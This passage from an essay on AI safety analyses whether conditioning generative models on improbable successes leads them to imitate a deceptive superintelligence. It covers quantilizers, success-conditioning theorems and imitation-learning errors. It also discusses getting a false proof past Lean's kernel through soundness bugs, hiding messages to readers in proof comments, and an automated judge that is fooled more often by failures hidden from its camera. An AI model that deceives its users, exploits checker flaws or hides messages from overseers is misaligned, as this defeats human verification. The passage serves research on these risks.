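Write *b* for the probability, in the predictor's estimation, that the deceptive system already exists, and *f* for the probability that it would produce this particular observation if it did. Let *h* be the probability that the observation comes about in some other way. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the deceptive system is behind the observation is

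$$\frac{bf}{bf + h}.$$

Suppose *b* is one in ten thousand. (This is purely for illustration. Hubinger and colleagues give no figure, but they think the true one could be quite high by the time anyone has a powerful enough predictor, if only because nobody can be sure what other AI laboratories have built.)

| Chance of the observation by other means, *h* | Share from the deceptive system if it always fakes the observation (*f* = 1) | Share if it does so one time in a hundred (*f* = 0.01) |
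|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 50% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99.99% | 99% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the breaking pump, with a deceptive superintelligence in place of the mechanical failure. If the disaster is that the deceptive system exists and the predictor imitates it, the catastrophe bound limits the conditioned risk to *b*/*p*, where *p* is the total probability of the observation. When *f* is 1, every world that contains the system also contains the observation, so the exact risk equals the bound.

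The result therefore depends almost entirely on *f*. For *f* to be close to 1, the system has to be able to fake the observation, have a reason to, and know which observation the user will choose. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly assume the ability, and say that the limit on safe requests falls in proportion as faking becomes less certain. The last column shows that if the faker is a hundred times less reliable, the user can ask for something a hundred times rarer at the same risk.

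I think the system's need to know the user's choice deserves more attention than its ability to fake an observation. Even a superintelligence can't make two incompatible observations occur. If users might condition on any of a thousand incompatible observations, *f* can't average more than one in a thousand across them. But a vague condition such as "a respected website publishes a full solution" is easy to guess and leaves the system free to write anything. A precise and arbitrary condition is harder to guess, but usually also less likely to come about honestly.

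### Fiction, prompts and the predictor's own output

A deceptive superintelligence is only one alternative explanation for an improbable observation. A predictor might infer that a textbook with the definitive solution to alignment is an April Fools' joke, or that a video with subtle violations of physics is a scene from an animated film.

GPT-3.5 gave an even more ordinary response when Hubinger and colleagues prompted it with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It wrote that there was no single solution, which is a sensible prediction because most articles with that title wouldn't contain one. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research organisation, the model produced something that at least claimed to be a full solution, but they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

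The predictor might also infer that the observation is a prompt. Prompts written to extract useful predictions exist, and a strange enough observation is better explained by someone prompting a model than by the event really happening. The predictor might then continue with a longer prompt instead of an answer. Or it might infer that it wrote the text itself, in which case almost any continuation counts as correct, because it is predicting its own output. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can reliably hide the artificial origin of their conditions, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, anyone with a computer can check the factors of a very large number, but a user who doesn't know the factors can't include them in a forged news report.

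In a stranger case, the people being simulated notice something odd. Suppose a company uses a predictor to simulate an interview with Bill Gates and bases its business decisions on the answers. The simulated Gates might work out from the questions that he is being simulated, and it's unclear how he would then respond.

Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the confusions over fiction, prompts and the predictor's own output to cause an existential catastrophe. A predictor that continues the prompt or writes a parody isn't much use, so developers have commercial reasons to fix these problems. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text labelled with its true date and web address, and conditioning on more observations. For the textbook, those could include its appearance online on several days other than April 1st, detailed technical reviews, and cryptographically signed endorsements from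 researchers.

Such fixes have a drawback related to the faking rule. Jokes are common, so fiction would explain many strange observations better than a hidden superintelligence would, and the user would get something useless but harmless. Each added observation makes fiction less likely. It also makes a genuine solution slightly less likely, since one might not have received all those reviews and endorsements. But it hardly changes the probability of a system that can fake anything. If the assumption about faking holds, a user who keeps adding evidence until no harmless explanation remains may be left with the hidden superintelligence.

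### Quantilizing a generative model

Adam Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors, had made a related argument in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). There, the reference distribution comes from a model trained on human writing, with a prompt saying that the author is a good person who wants to accomplish some task. If the builder draws one sample and uses it, the result should be about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It almost certainly won't take over the world or solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the reference distribution.

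The builder can ask for an extremely capable person instead. That raises the quality but brings the risks of capable people, such as a biologist whose useful invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. The builder can go further by drawing many samples and keeping the best. The model might then produce the work of a biologist more able than anyone alive, a real biologist on the best day of their career, or a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and good biologist. Jermyn argues that quantilizing gains power only by moving away from the distribution the builder trusts, and that the same movement makes it dangerous.

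Jermyn also suspects that developers would do better to use the computing power for a larger model, because the number of samples needed grows so quickly with the amount of selection.

One commenter on the post replied that quantilizers were supposed to be safer than systems built in other ways, when the reference is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering, but were never supposed to make generative models safer. The commenter thought the statistical trade-off mattered less than the possibility that the training distribution was unsafe from the start. Jermyn admits to not having understood targeted impact, a technique in Taylor's original paper that was meant to avoid the trade-off.

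Taylor's theorem implies that the *guarantee* weakens as the power grows. Whether the actual danger grows at the same rate depends on what the best-scoring samples contain. If deceptive AIs are far rarer than inspired biologists in the model's distribution, and score no higher, more filtering does not change the ratio between them. Jermyn's worry applies only if the deceptive AI scores better, or keeps succeeding at tasks where even the inspired biologist fails, as in the chess example.

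### Benign worlds and worlds without AI

Hubinger and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument in a footnote. A predictor asked for extraordinarily good present-day alignment research might infer that the user means a counterfactual world in which the field is further along. That world could differ from ours in many other ways, none of them necessarily sinister. This would limit how improbable the scenario gets, and so how strange the predictions become.

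In the running example, ordinary researchers have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the solution, and the deceptive system always fakes it. Suppose the predictor also gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a world where the field is decades ahead and such a paper would be unremarkable. The deceptive system's share then drops from 99% to about 9%, because the benign world, though unlikely, is still likelier than the deceptive system.

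It's not clear that the benign world would be the more probable explanation. A predictor trained on the alignment literature has a lot of evidence about how far the field has got, and all of it counts against the benign world. A system that is good at hiding would leave much less evidence against itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggest removing the material that contradicts the benign world from the training data, which might work as long as the predictor doesn't learn to predict the filtering.

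A user can also try to condition on a world with less AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider disasters that destroy chip factories, a collapse in AI funding, a solar flare, and a nuclear war after which surviving safety researchers keep working for a long time. If the predictor gives the war one chance in a thousand, and the survivors would then have an even chance of solving the problem, the honest route has a probability of one in two thousand. That is five times the probability of the deceptive system, whose share is then about one in six. This is much lower than 99% but still worrying.

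The predictor's probabilities matter here, not the user's. If the predictor models international politics better than the user does and assigns the war a one-in-a-million probability, then asking for the war plus the solution is as bad as asking for the solution alone. A user can check this by getting the predictor's forecasts, at least when the condition is about the future. No condition on future events can bring the probability of faking below the probability that the deceptive system already exists. Training the predictor only on older data would lower that minimum, because such a system was less plausible then, but it would leave out all the newer data.

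Spreading the work across many short runs keeps each request modest, though feeding the results of one run into the next would make the later requests improbable again. Even a small risk per run also accumulates. If each run has an independent 1% chance of imitating a deceptive system, a user should expect one such output per hundred runs. The risk need not accumulate if the predictor assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to the existence of deceptive systems, because then either all the runs are safe or all are dangerous, and only the user is uncertain which.

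Hubinger and colleagues accept that some requests are out of reach, because asking for anything beyond what a conceivable human society could produce practically guarantees that the predictor will imitate an AI. They think careful conditioning has promise for less demanding requests.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Another response is to accept only outputs that a machine can check, whatever their source. A valid proof is valid even if a malign superintelligence wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues considered this in 2023 and thought it would be of little use, because people don't know how to verify most of what they want from a powerful AI, and any checking system probably has weaknesses, especially if people then read the output. For the rest of their analysis, they assumed that looking at a malign superintelligence's output is always fatal.

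A good case to set against this view is the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

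The proof is 17 million lines of code, too long for any human to check. It is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the *kernel*, tests every step against basic logical axioms. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct within a day of its release.

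Verifying the proof took more than the kernel's approval. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement more than a year before the proof existed, so people had fixed the success condition independently of the AI that later met it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't reach them.

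Together these checks rule out a false theorem, whatever produced the proof. The Riemann hypothesis would be just as true if a predictor had output the same 17 million lines while imitating a deceptive superintelligence. Goals of this kind are therefore an exception to the view that improbable successes can't be trusted.

The exception depends on the checks being as thorough as these were. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from the mathematics blog Xena, describes how a claim of this sort can mislead. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Small slips in a statement can also change its meaning. For example, an obvious way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. When the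 AI company Axiom announced a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones.

The checker can be wrong too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that Lean accepted the proof only because of a bug in its kernel, which the developers fixed an hour after receiving a report. According to the July release notes for Lean (2026), an independent checker called nanoda didn't have the bug, but Kumar could combine the bug with an unrelated flaw in nanoda to get a false proof past both checkers. By September, AI-driven testing had found three more such flaws,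 which the developers had fixed, according to the next set of notes from Lean (2026).

Kumar's disproof of Collatz is a small example of the view in this section. Lean was very unlikely to accept such a disproof, and when it did, the cause was a flaw in the test. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it cheated, but bets that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny. A false proof is much harder to get past several independently written checkers, because it has to exploit a different flaw in each.

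Even a perfect checker checks only the proof. When Xena's author first tried to compile 13 million lines of AI-written Lean code, he did so inside a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer, because such code could in theory delete the user's files. A checker also doesn't check the accompanying explanations, which people will want to read when the proof itself is too long. And because it accepts every valid proof, a proof's author with other motives could choose among valid proofs, or put a message to the reader in the comments. People who learn only whether the proof is valid are much less exposed to this than people who study the text, but they won't learn the mathematics that way.

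Alignment has no formal statement comparable to Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A checker could confirm a theorem about a formal model of some AI system, but people would still have to judge whether the theorem means what they hope it means. If they rely on the predictor to explain the theorem's meaning, they are again trusting its unchecked output.

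## The view that conditioning is cautious unless too much is asked

Conditioning on success keeps the reference policy's successes in their original proportions, so a strange way of succeeding can dominate only if the ordinary ways are even rarer. People who find conditioning reassuring start from this fact. They accept that asking for a one-in-a-trillion outcome is dangerous, but they think most useful requests are for far more likely outcomes.

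### Rescues are commoner than explosions

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks the story of the Outcome Pump is wrong because Yudkowsky wrote it before anyone had described quantilizers. Firefighters carry people out of burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and throw people out, so a pump that samples histories by their likelihood should almost always produce a rescue, unless its settings strongly favour the explosion. Kwa concludes that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe, rather than all wishes, as Yudkowsky had concluded.

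Kwa contrasts a lenient and a strict setting of the pump. Under the lenient setting, time never resets if the mother is more than 100 metres away after twenty minutes, and otherwise it resets with probability 0.999. The strict setting allows only five seconds and resets time after a failure with probability 0.999999. Kwa expects the lenient setting to save her in most cases and the strict one to cause something weird.

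Some invented numbers show why. Resetting each failure with probability *r* keeps all the successes but only a fraction 1 − *r* of the failures, so it multiplies the odds of success by 1/(1 − *r*). Suppose firefighters would get the mother out within twenty minutes 5% of the time and an explosion would throw her clear one time in a million.

| Setting | Firefighters rescue her | Explosion throws her clear | She stays inside |
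|---|---|---|---|
| No pump, twenty minutes | 5% | 0.0001% | 95% |
| Twenty minutes, *r* = 0.999 | 98% | 0.002% | 2% |
| Five seconds, *r* = 0.999999 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The reset probability *r* also limits how much the pump can favor any history. However improbable the wish, no history can become more than 1/(1 − *r*) times as likely as before, which is a thousand times under the lenient setting. If the wish's probability is much lower than 1 − *r*, the pump mostly leaves the world as it was. A KL penalty has the same effect, with *r* = 0.999 corresponding to a penalty weight β of about 0.145. The owner keeps this guarantee only by accepting that the wish may fail.

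### What the pump resamples

One commenter defended the story by pointing out that it refers to a project for wording wishes so precisely that a hostile genie can't twist them. But the pump isn't hostile, and Yudkowsky's claim that it is as dangerous as a hostile genie could be false.

The same commenter then made the better objection that the pump samples from physics, not from anyone's expectations. When the owner says that a rescue has a 5% chance, most of that uncertainty may be ignorance about, for example, whether a fire engine is already two streets away or nobody has called one. If the engine is on its way, the rescue was going to happen anyway and the pump has nothing to do. If nobody has called, the pump has to find a rescue among whatever physical chance can still change in the next few minutes, and that might be astronomically unlikely. The owner's modest 5% would then be a mixture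 of near-certainties and near-impossibilities, and the pump would change the outcome only in the near-impossible cases.

Kwa agreed that the owner's own estimates don't count, but thought the argument still held unless the building was practically certain to kill the mother from that moment on. Neither side knew how much quantum randomness can alter events within five minutes, and the answer depends heavily on this.

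They also disagreed about which outcomes are easiest to reach by small physical changes. The commenter expected a chain reaction set off by something like a tiny rise in temperature, and doubted that small disturbances could change a firefighter's mind, because brains are highly redundant. Others replied that neurons are very small compared with a hole in a gas pipe, and that a leak gives little control over where the gas goes, so a small change in a brain or a fault in the pump's own sensors might be likelier than an explosion. The commenter admitted that they had no proof and distrusted any reasoning about events that improbable.

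If the pump works this way, the story may be about a different fault, which is the distribution the pump samples from. A machine that samples from a bizarre distribution will give bizarre results for many wishes, however they are worded. The commenter accepted this reading and replied that physics is itself a bizarre and inhuman distribution, as are many others that someone might want to sample from. The discussion did not settle whether a neural network is one of them.

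A builder who conditions a policy trained on human behaviour is better off than the pump's owner, at least if the training worked, because the policy already gives ordinary human solutions substantial probability. A predictor is better still, because when it conditions on the mother being safe, it can infer that the fire engine was already on its way. Kwa's argument from base rates therefore applies better to a predictor than to the pump in the story.

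### Paperclips from a shop

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a 2022 post, applies the idea to predictors. If a prompt describes an asteroid about to strike the Earth and then introduces the last public broadcast, a strong generative model should predict a broadcast from the most likely version of that world, one that reflects how society would have changed by then and when communications would fail. The model ranks outcomes by how likely they are rather than by a score of how good they are.

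The post's best example is about paperclips. A standard worry in AI safety is a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips by converting everything it can reach into them. If someone asks a generative model for a world with a lot of paperclips, the most likely such world is one where a person bought them at a shop.

This reassurance holds as long as an ordinary supplier could account for however many paperclips "a lot" means. A shop could account for a thousand, and a factory for a hundred million. No ordinary business could account for more paperclips than the Earth has iron to make, and a model that has to predict a world with that many would probably draw on science fiction or predict the machine that everyone was worried about.

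The post compares a generative model to an outcome pump weighted by the present state of the world, and describes how even favoring likely outcomes can surprise the user. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Yudkowsky, wizards have a device that sends objects back in time. Someone might plan to receive a slip of paper with a password on it, and to change what is written on it before sending it back unless the password is correct. They would expect to get the right password, since that would make history consistent, but a simpler history is also consistent, in which the slip has only a warning not to mess with time.

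The author also worries that if a condition is improbable enough, a simulated person in the predicted world has stronger reasons to suspect a simulation and might then behave deceptively. The user could exclude such people by adding a condition, such as that the simulated researcher is very sceptical of arguments about simulation, but each extra condition can take the predicted world further from the ordinary one.

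All of this assumes that the model samples by likelihood, which may fail when a prediction affects its own truth. If everyone trusts a model's forecast that a share price will rise, people buy and the price rises. The model might choose among such self-fulfilling forecasts according to how likely they are, which would keep it close to the normal world. It might instead search separately for predictions that make themselves true, which would remove the safety that comes from likelihood. One remedy is to score the model only on text that already exists, so that influencing the world never improves its score. This rules out training on human feedback and may make the model worse at predicting a future in which people use it. Training might also produce a system with goals of its own that behaves like a predictor only while doing so serves those goals.

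Carey objects more directly to relying on language models as quantilizers. The fraction they keep equals the probability that a person would have written the prompt, which is so small that the guarantee is very weak. If each word of a twenty-word prompt had a one-in-fifty chance of coming next, the whole prompt would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁴, and no reference policy is safe enough to make such a loose bound useful.

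Carey is right about the guarantee, but the number greatly overstates the danger, because almost all of the improbability comes from the exact wording. A request for a shopping list is no more dangerous because nobody has phrased it in those twenty words before, and if the wording is unrelated to harm, it does not raise the actual risk at all. Kwa's argument depends on the probability of the unusual thing the prompt describes, which is harder to calculate than the probability of the words. A user who writes a long, detailed prompt may not notice how small that probability has become.

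### Success conditioning as cautious improvement

Russo argues formally that conditioning is cautious when a policy chooses actions in sequence. In a given situation, let *Q*(*a*) be the chance of eventual success after action *a* if the reference policy makes all the later choices, and let *V* be the average of *Q*(*a*) over the reference policy's choice of *a*. The probability ratio of each action is then *Q*(*a*)/*V*.

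Many training methods improve a policy within a *trust region*. They estimate how much each change would raise performance and pick the best change within a fixed distance of the old policy, because the estimate becomes unreliable further out. The developer normally has to choose that distance. Russo proves that success conditioning, which involves no explicit optimisation at all, is the exact solution to a problem of this kind:

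$$\max_{\pi}\; L(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\big) \;\le\; \sum_s d^+(s)\, I(s).$$

Here *L*(π) is the first-order estimate of the gain in the success rate, and *d*⁺(*s*) is how often, on average, a successful run of the reference visits situation *s*. The last quantity, *I*(*s*), is what Russo calls the *action-influence*:

$$I(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q}{\text{mean of } Q}\right)^2,$$

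with both taken over the reference policy's choices in that situation. It measures how much the choice of action matters to the outcome. If every action has the same chance of success, or if the reference always does the same thing, the influence is zero.

The theorem rests on an identity, which takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the agent makes one choice with the conditioned policy and then goes back to the reference. Its average chance of success is the sum of π₀(*a*)*Q*(*a*)/*V* times *Q*(*a*), or 𝔼[*Q*²]/*V*. As a proportion of the old chance *V*, the gain is

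$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{V^2} - 1 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V^2} = I(s).$$

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the probability ratio and 1. Since the ratio is *Q*/*V*, the divergence equals Var(*Q*)/*V*². So the relative gain, the distance moved and the action-influence are the same number. If the agent also uses the conditioned policy for all its later choices, its chance of success from that situation rises by at least this proportion. Exact conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate.

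The two slot machines from earlier, with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, are an example of small influence. Their success rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the influence, the chi-squared divergence and the relative gain are all 0.0001. Playing only the better machine would have raised the success rate by 0.005, but conditioning raises it by just 1% of that amount.

Russo considers this the typical way for success conditioning to fail. The policy hardly changes, whereas other methods can fail by jumping to a policy that performs badly in use. The builder can detect the failure by computing the chi-squared divergence, which requires only the two policies and the successful runs already collected. The calculation must use the full distribution over actions at each step, because using only the action taken gives a biased answer. The builder can also condition repeatedly,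 and Brun and Sun prove that this leads in the limit to the best policy available among the actions the reference policy ever takes.

### A rare success that depends on the choice of action

The theorem limits how far the policy moves, but the limit comes from the data and can be very large. Since *Q* is never more than 1, the influence can reach 1/*V* − 1. When the reference succeeds once in a thousand runs, the influence can be anywhere from 0 to 999.

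Suppose an agent makes a single decision. The reference policy takes one particular action with probability 0.001, and this action succeeds 90% of the time. Every other action succeeds 0.01% of the time. The base success rate is

$$p = 0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.001,$$

and the conditioned policy takes the rare action with probability 0.0009/*p*, which is about 0.90. It then succeeds 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, of the time. The chi-squared divergence is about 809, and the success rate is about 810 times the old one, as the identity requires.

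The table compares this case with three others that have practically the same *p*.

| How success comes about | Chi-squared divergence | Conditioned success rate | KL divergence (nats) | Best achievable success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action succeeds 0.1% of the time | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| One action in ten succeeds 1% of the time, the rest never | 9 | 1% | 2.3 | 1% |
| One action in a thousand succeeds 90% of the time, the rest 0.01% | 809 | 81% | 5.9 | 90% |
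| One action in a thousand always succeeds, the rest never | 999 | 100% | 6.9 | 100% |

In the first row, the conditioned policy would not change however strongly a builder demanded success. In the last row, it behaves completely differently from the reference. Russo's description of the method as cautious therefore fits when rare successes come from luck, but not when they come from a rare choice that works, because conditioning then makes that choice the normal one.

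The table also shows why ln(1/*p*) is only a lower bound on the KL divergence from the original policy needed to guarantee success. The bound is 6.9 nats in every row, but that much divergence is enough to guarantee success only in the last row. In the third row, always taking the rare action also requires 6.9 nats but succeeds 90% of the time, and no larger divergence can raise that rate. Even the 81% success rate requires more divergence than the earlier formula suggests. The formula gives a minimum of 5.1 nats for a policy that can choose its outcomes directly, but this agent can choose only its actions and needs 5.9.

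### Luck that a policy can't copy

The conditioned policy in the third row fails 19% of the time, although it imitates only successful runs. About 9 of those percentage points come from the rare action, which fails a tenth of the time. The filter removed those failures from the runs the policy imitates, but they return when the policy takes the action itself. The other 10 points come from ordinary actions, which succeed one time in ten thousand. Those lucky runs make up a tenth of all successes, so the policy spends a tenth of its runs on actions that almost never work.

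*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling game to show how badly this can turn out. An agent has three actions, and the reference takes each a third of the time. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles, one of which pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If we keep only the runs that paid exactly 1, two thirds of them took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A policy that copies them averages −0.17, although the safe action would have paid 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the gamble paid 1 every time it was taken in the runs the policy learned from.

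This is consistent with Russo's guarantee. If success means a payoff of exactly 1, the reference succeeds half the time and the conditioned policy 83% of the time, so the success rate rose as guaranteed. The losses fall outside the success event. Russo attributes the earlier reports of failure to this kind of mismatch between the condition and what people care about, and finds that the mismatch can also appear when a builder conditions on a very high return.

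Paster and colleagues prove exactly when a conditioned policy can rely on reaching its goal. Assume unlimited data and a model that learns it perfectly. The policy then reaches the goal every time if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid \text{history}) = P(s_t \mid \text{history, goal reached})$$

for each new state $s_t$. In words, someone who knows what has happened so far must learn nothing more about the environment's next move from being told that the goal was reached. The worked case fails this test. After the rare action, the environment delivers success 90% of the time, but among runs that reached the goal it did so 100% of the time.

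To fix this, Paster and colleagues condition on something the agent controls. Their method, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into clusters so that knowing a run's cluster doesn't help predict the environment's moves. It then labels every run with the average return of its cluster and conditions on that average. In the gambling game, each cluster might contain the runs that took one particular action, and only the safe action has an average of 1. On a scale where 1 is the best possible expected score, Paster and colleagues report 1.0 for ESPER on this game and −0.02 for ordinary conditioning. The scores were 0.99 and 0.80 on the board game Connect Four with a randomised opponent, and 0.81 and 0.57 on the number puzzle 2048.

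*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that clustering only postpones the problem, because the clusters can still contain information about chance events that the policy can't reliably reproduce. Whether this matters in practice presumably depends on how well the clustering works, and the Connect Four result suggests it can work well. Clustering would be harder when successes are very rare, because a builder with ten successful runs can hardly tell a skilful cluster from a lucky one.

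In text generation the whole gap disappears. Suppose the rare action is an unusual opening sentence, after which the model writes a successful text 90% of the time. The other 10% fail because of the model's own random choice of later words, and conditioning changes those choices too. The conditioned model still uses the unusual opening nine times in ten, but its success rate is now 100% whichever opening it uses, and the KL divergence is the full 6.9 nats.

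Russo shows that small training errors have a limited effect in this setting. If the trained model's average loss on successful texts is Δ nats per text above the best possible, its success rate is within √(Δ/2) of the ideal. An excess of 0.02 nats therefore lowers the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. The guarantee is weaker for a language model that browses the web or runs programs, because luck again affects the outcome.

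### Measured success and unmeasured harm

Russo claims that exact success conditioning can't cause a dangerous shift in behaviour. The theorem supports this for the measured success rate, but it doesn't cover harms that the success event leaves out. Suppose the rare action in the worked case also does serious damage half the time, and the other actions never do any. Every statement in the theorem still holds, but the reference policy causes damage once in 2,000 runs and the conditioned policy causes it in 45% of runs.

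The chi-squared constraint doesn't prevent this, because its budget equals the action-influence. The action-influence is 809 here because the rare action is so much better than the rest. A builder who computes the divergence before using the policy would at least see that it is 809 and know that the new policy depends on actions the reference hardly ever took.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about effects that the success rate doesn't measure. A simulated robot arm had to put a small cube in a tray, and after each round the training kept only the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged pictures of the results but had no influence on the training. The success rate was 97.0% with training and 66.8% without it. One common failure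 was a "hover", where the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor. Hovers that the judge wrongly passed as successes fell from 5.0% of all attempts to 0.9%.

But the judge now passed 50.0% of the remaining hovers, up from 31.1%, because the training had removed the obvious failures faster than the ones that looked like successes. More of the remaining hovers were below the rim of the tray, where the camera couldn't see the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

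On balance this result favours the optimists, since the total number of undetected failures fell by more than four fifths. But the untrained policy already succeeded at this task two times in three, so the result is little evidence about extreme conditioning. Selection also caused only part of the 19-percentage-point rise in the judge's error rate on hovers. When Guan and colleagues refitted the controller to all the attempts, good and bad, this alone raised the rate by about 10 points. Still, their judge would have become less reliable on the remaining hovers even though nobody trained the robot to fool it.

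A harder problem for the cautious view is that an agent can face a very improbable target even when its overall goal is easy. Suppose the writer's computer crashes and destroys the draft on half of all mornings, and the magazine always takes the essay on the others. The base success rate is about one half, so nobody would call the overall target extreme. But after a crash, the writer can get an essay accepted that day only by copying someone else's, which the reference writer does once in a million crashes.

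If the builder could replay whole mornings, as the Outcome Pump does, almost all the successes would be mornings without a crash, and only one in a million would involve copying. But an agent can't prevent the crashes. After each one, it can only imitate what the reference did when it succeeded after a crash, which was always to copy. The conditioned writer therefore copies on half of all mornings, a million times as often as the reference, although 1/*p* is only 2. The success rate doubles, exactly as Russo's theorem allows.

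The diagnostic that should reveal this, Russo's total, is only about 1. The chi-squared divergence after a crash is close to a million, but the total weights each situation by how often it occurs in *successful* runs of the reference, and only one in a million of those runs includes a crash. If the builder weighted the same divergences by how often each situation occurs on the new writer's actual mornings, the total would be about 500,000.

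The builder could fix the problem by asking for less after a crash. If an honest message to the editor about the lost draft also counts as success, the conditioned writer nearly always sends one, as the reference did, and still copies after only one crash in a million. But the builder must anticipate crashes and any other bad luck that would leave the agent with only improbable ways to succeed.

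## The view that the reference policy is the weak point

The catastrophe bound multiplies the reference policy's existing risk, so any error in estimating that risk passes in full into the guarantee. Some people think such errors matter more than the rarity of success, including the commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* who worried less about filtering than about an unsafe training distribution. The commenter also took seriously the amount of computation that filtering requires, but thought that training a second model on the filtered outputs might avoid it.

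Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee depends on a limit to each action's hidden harm, the gap between its score and its true value. Jermyn agreed, and doubted that any useful limit exists. Taylor's theorem needs only the average harm under the reference policy to be finite. But if a single action can do arbitrarily large harm, nobody can estimate that average by watching the policy run. A policy that does a trillion units of harm once in a billion runs averages 1,000 units per run, but a builder who watches a million runs will almost certainly see none of it.

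### The human and the imitator

Nobody can write down the policy of a careful human, so in practice the builder trains a model to imitate people and uses it as the reference. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine how this substitution affects reinforcement learning with a KL limit.

In their simplest example, a single yes-or-no choice, a trusted human never presses a certain button, and the imitator presses it with probability 0.005. Training makes the human's divergence from the imitator small, and here it is −ln(0.995), about 0.005 nats. A new agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the human, because it sometimes presses the button and the human never does. The divergence from the human would still be infinite if 0.005 were replaced with any smaller positive number.

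An imitator that learns from examples has good reason to assign some probability to pressing the button. If it starts by treating every pressing rate as equally likely and then sees the human decline *n* times in a row, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the human presses next time. After a million refusals, this is still about one in a million. The human may have a firm principle against pressing, but the record is also consistent with someone who presses once in ten million times.

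The number that goes into the catastrophe bound is therefore the imitator's disaster probability. Suppose the human would cause a disaster once in 10¹² runs and the imitator does so once in 10⁷, and the builder requires certain success:

| Imitator's base success rate *p* | Limit if the human's risk applied | Limit from the imitator's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ |
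| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |

At *p* = 10⁻⁶, a builder who thinks of the reference as "the human" expects a risk of disaster of at most one in a million. The correct limit is one in ten, which the agent reaches if all of the imitator's disasters are also successes. The rarity of success still matters, because the same faulty imitator is tolerable at *p* = 0.1.

The fault wouldn't be noticeable in the training loss, because giving the disaster a probability of 10⁻⁷ instead of the correct 10⁻¹² raises the average loss by only about 10⁻⁷ nats per run. Ten million runs of the imitator would produce one disaster on average, so sampling could reveal the fault, but only if the runs are harmless simulations and somebody recognises the disaster.

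### Simple behaviour in new situations

Cohen and colleagues argue that the imitator's errors favour exactly the behaviour a reward-seeking agent would want, and prove it for an idealised imitator. This imitator considers every computable way the human might behave. It gives each program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. This is *Solomonoff induction*, which no computer can run exactly. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or recognises it.

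Suppose an event *E* of a kind that has never occurred before now occurs. Let *V*\* be the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve from here, as the same Bayesian mixture predicts the world, and let *v* be any number below *V*\*. The theorem guarantees a policy π whose expected utility exceeds *v* and whose divergence from the imitator ξ, in bits, satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;<\; K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d.$$

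- *K*(*U*) is the complexity of the utility function. A program that adds up rewards is very short.
- *K*(*E*) is the complexity of recognising the new event, so the bound is tightest for events that are easy to describe.
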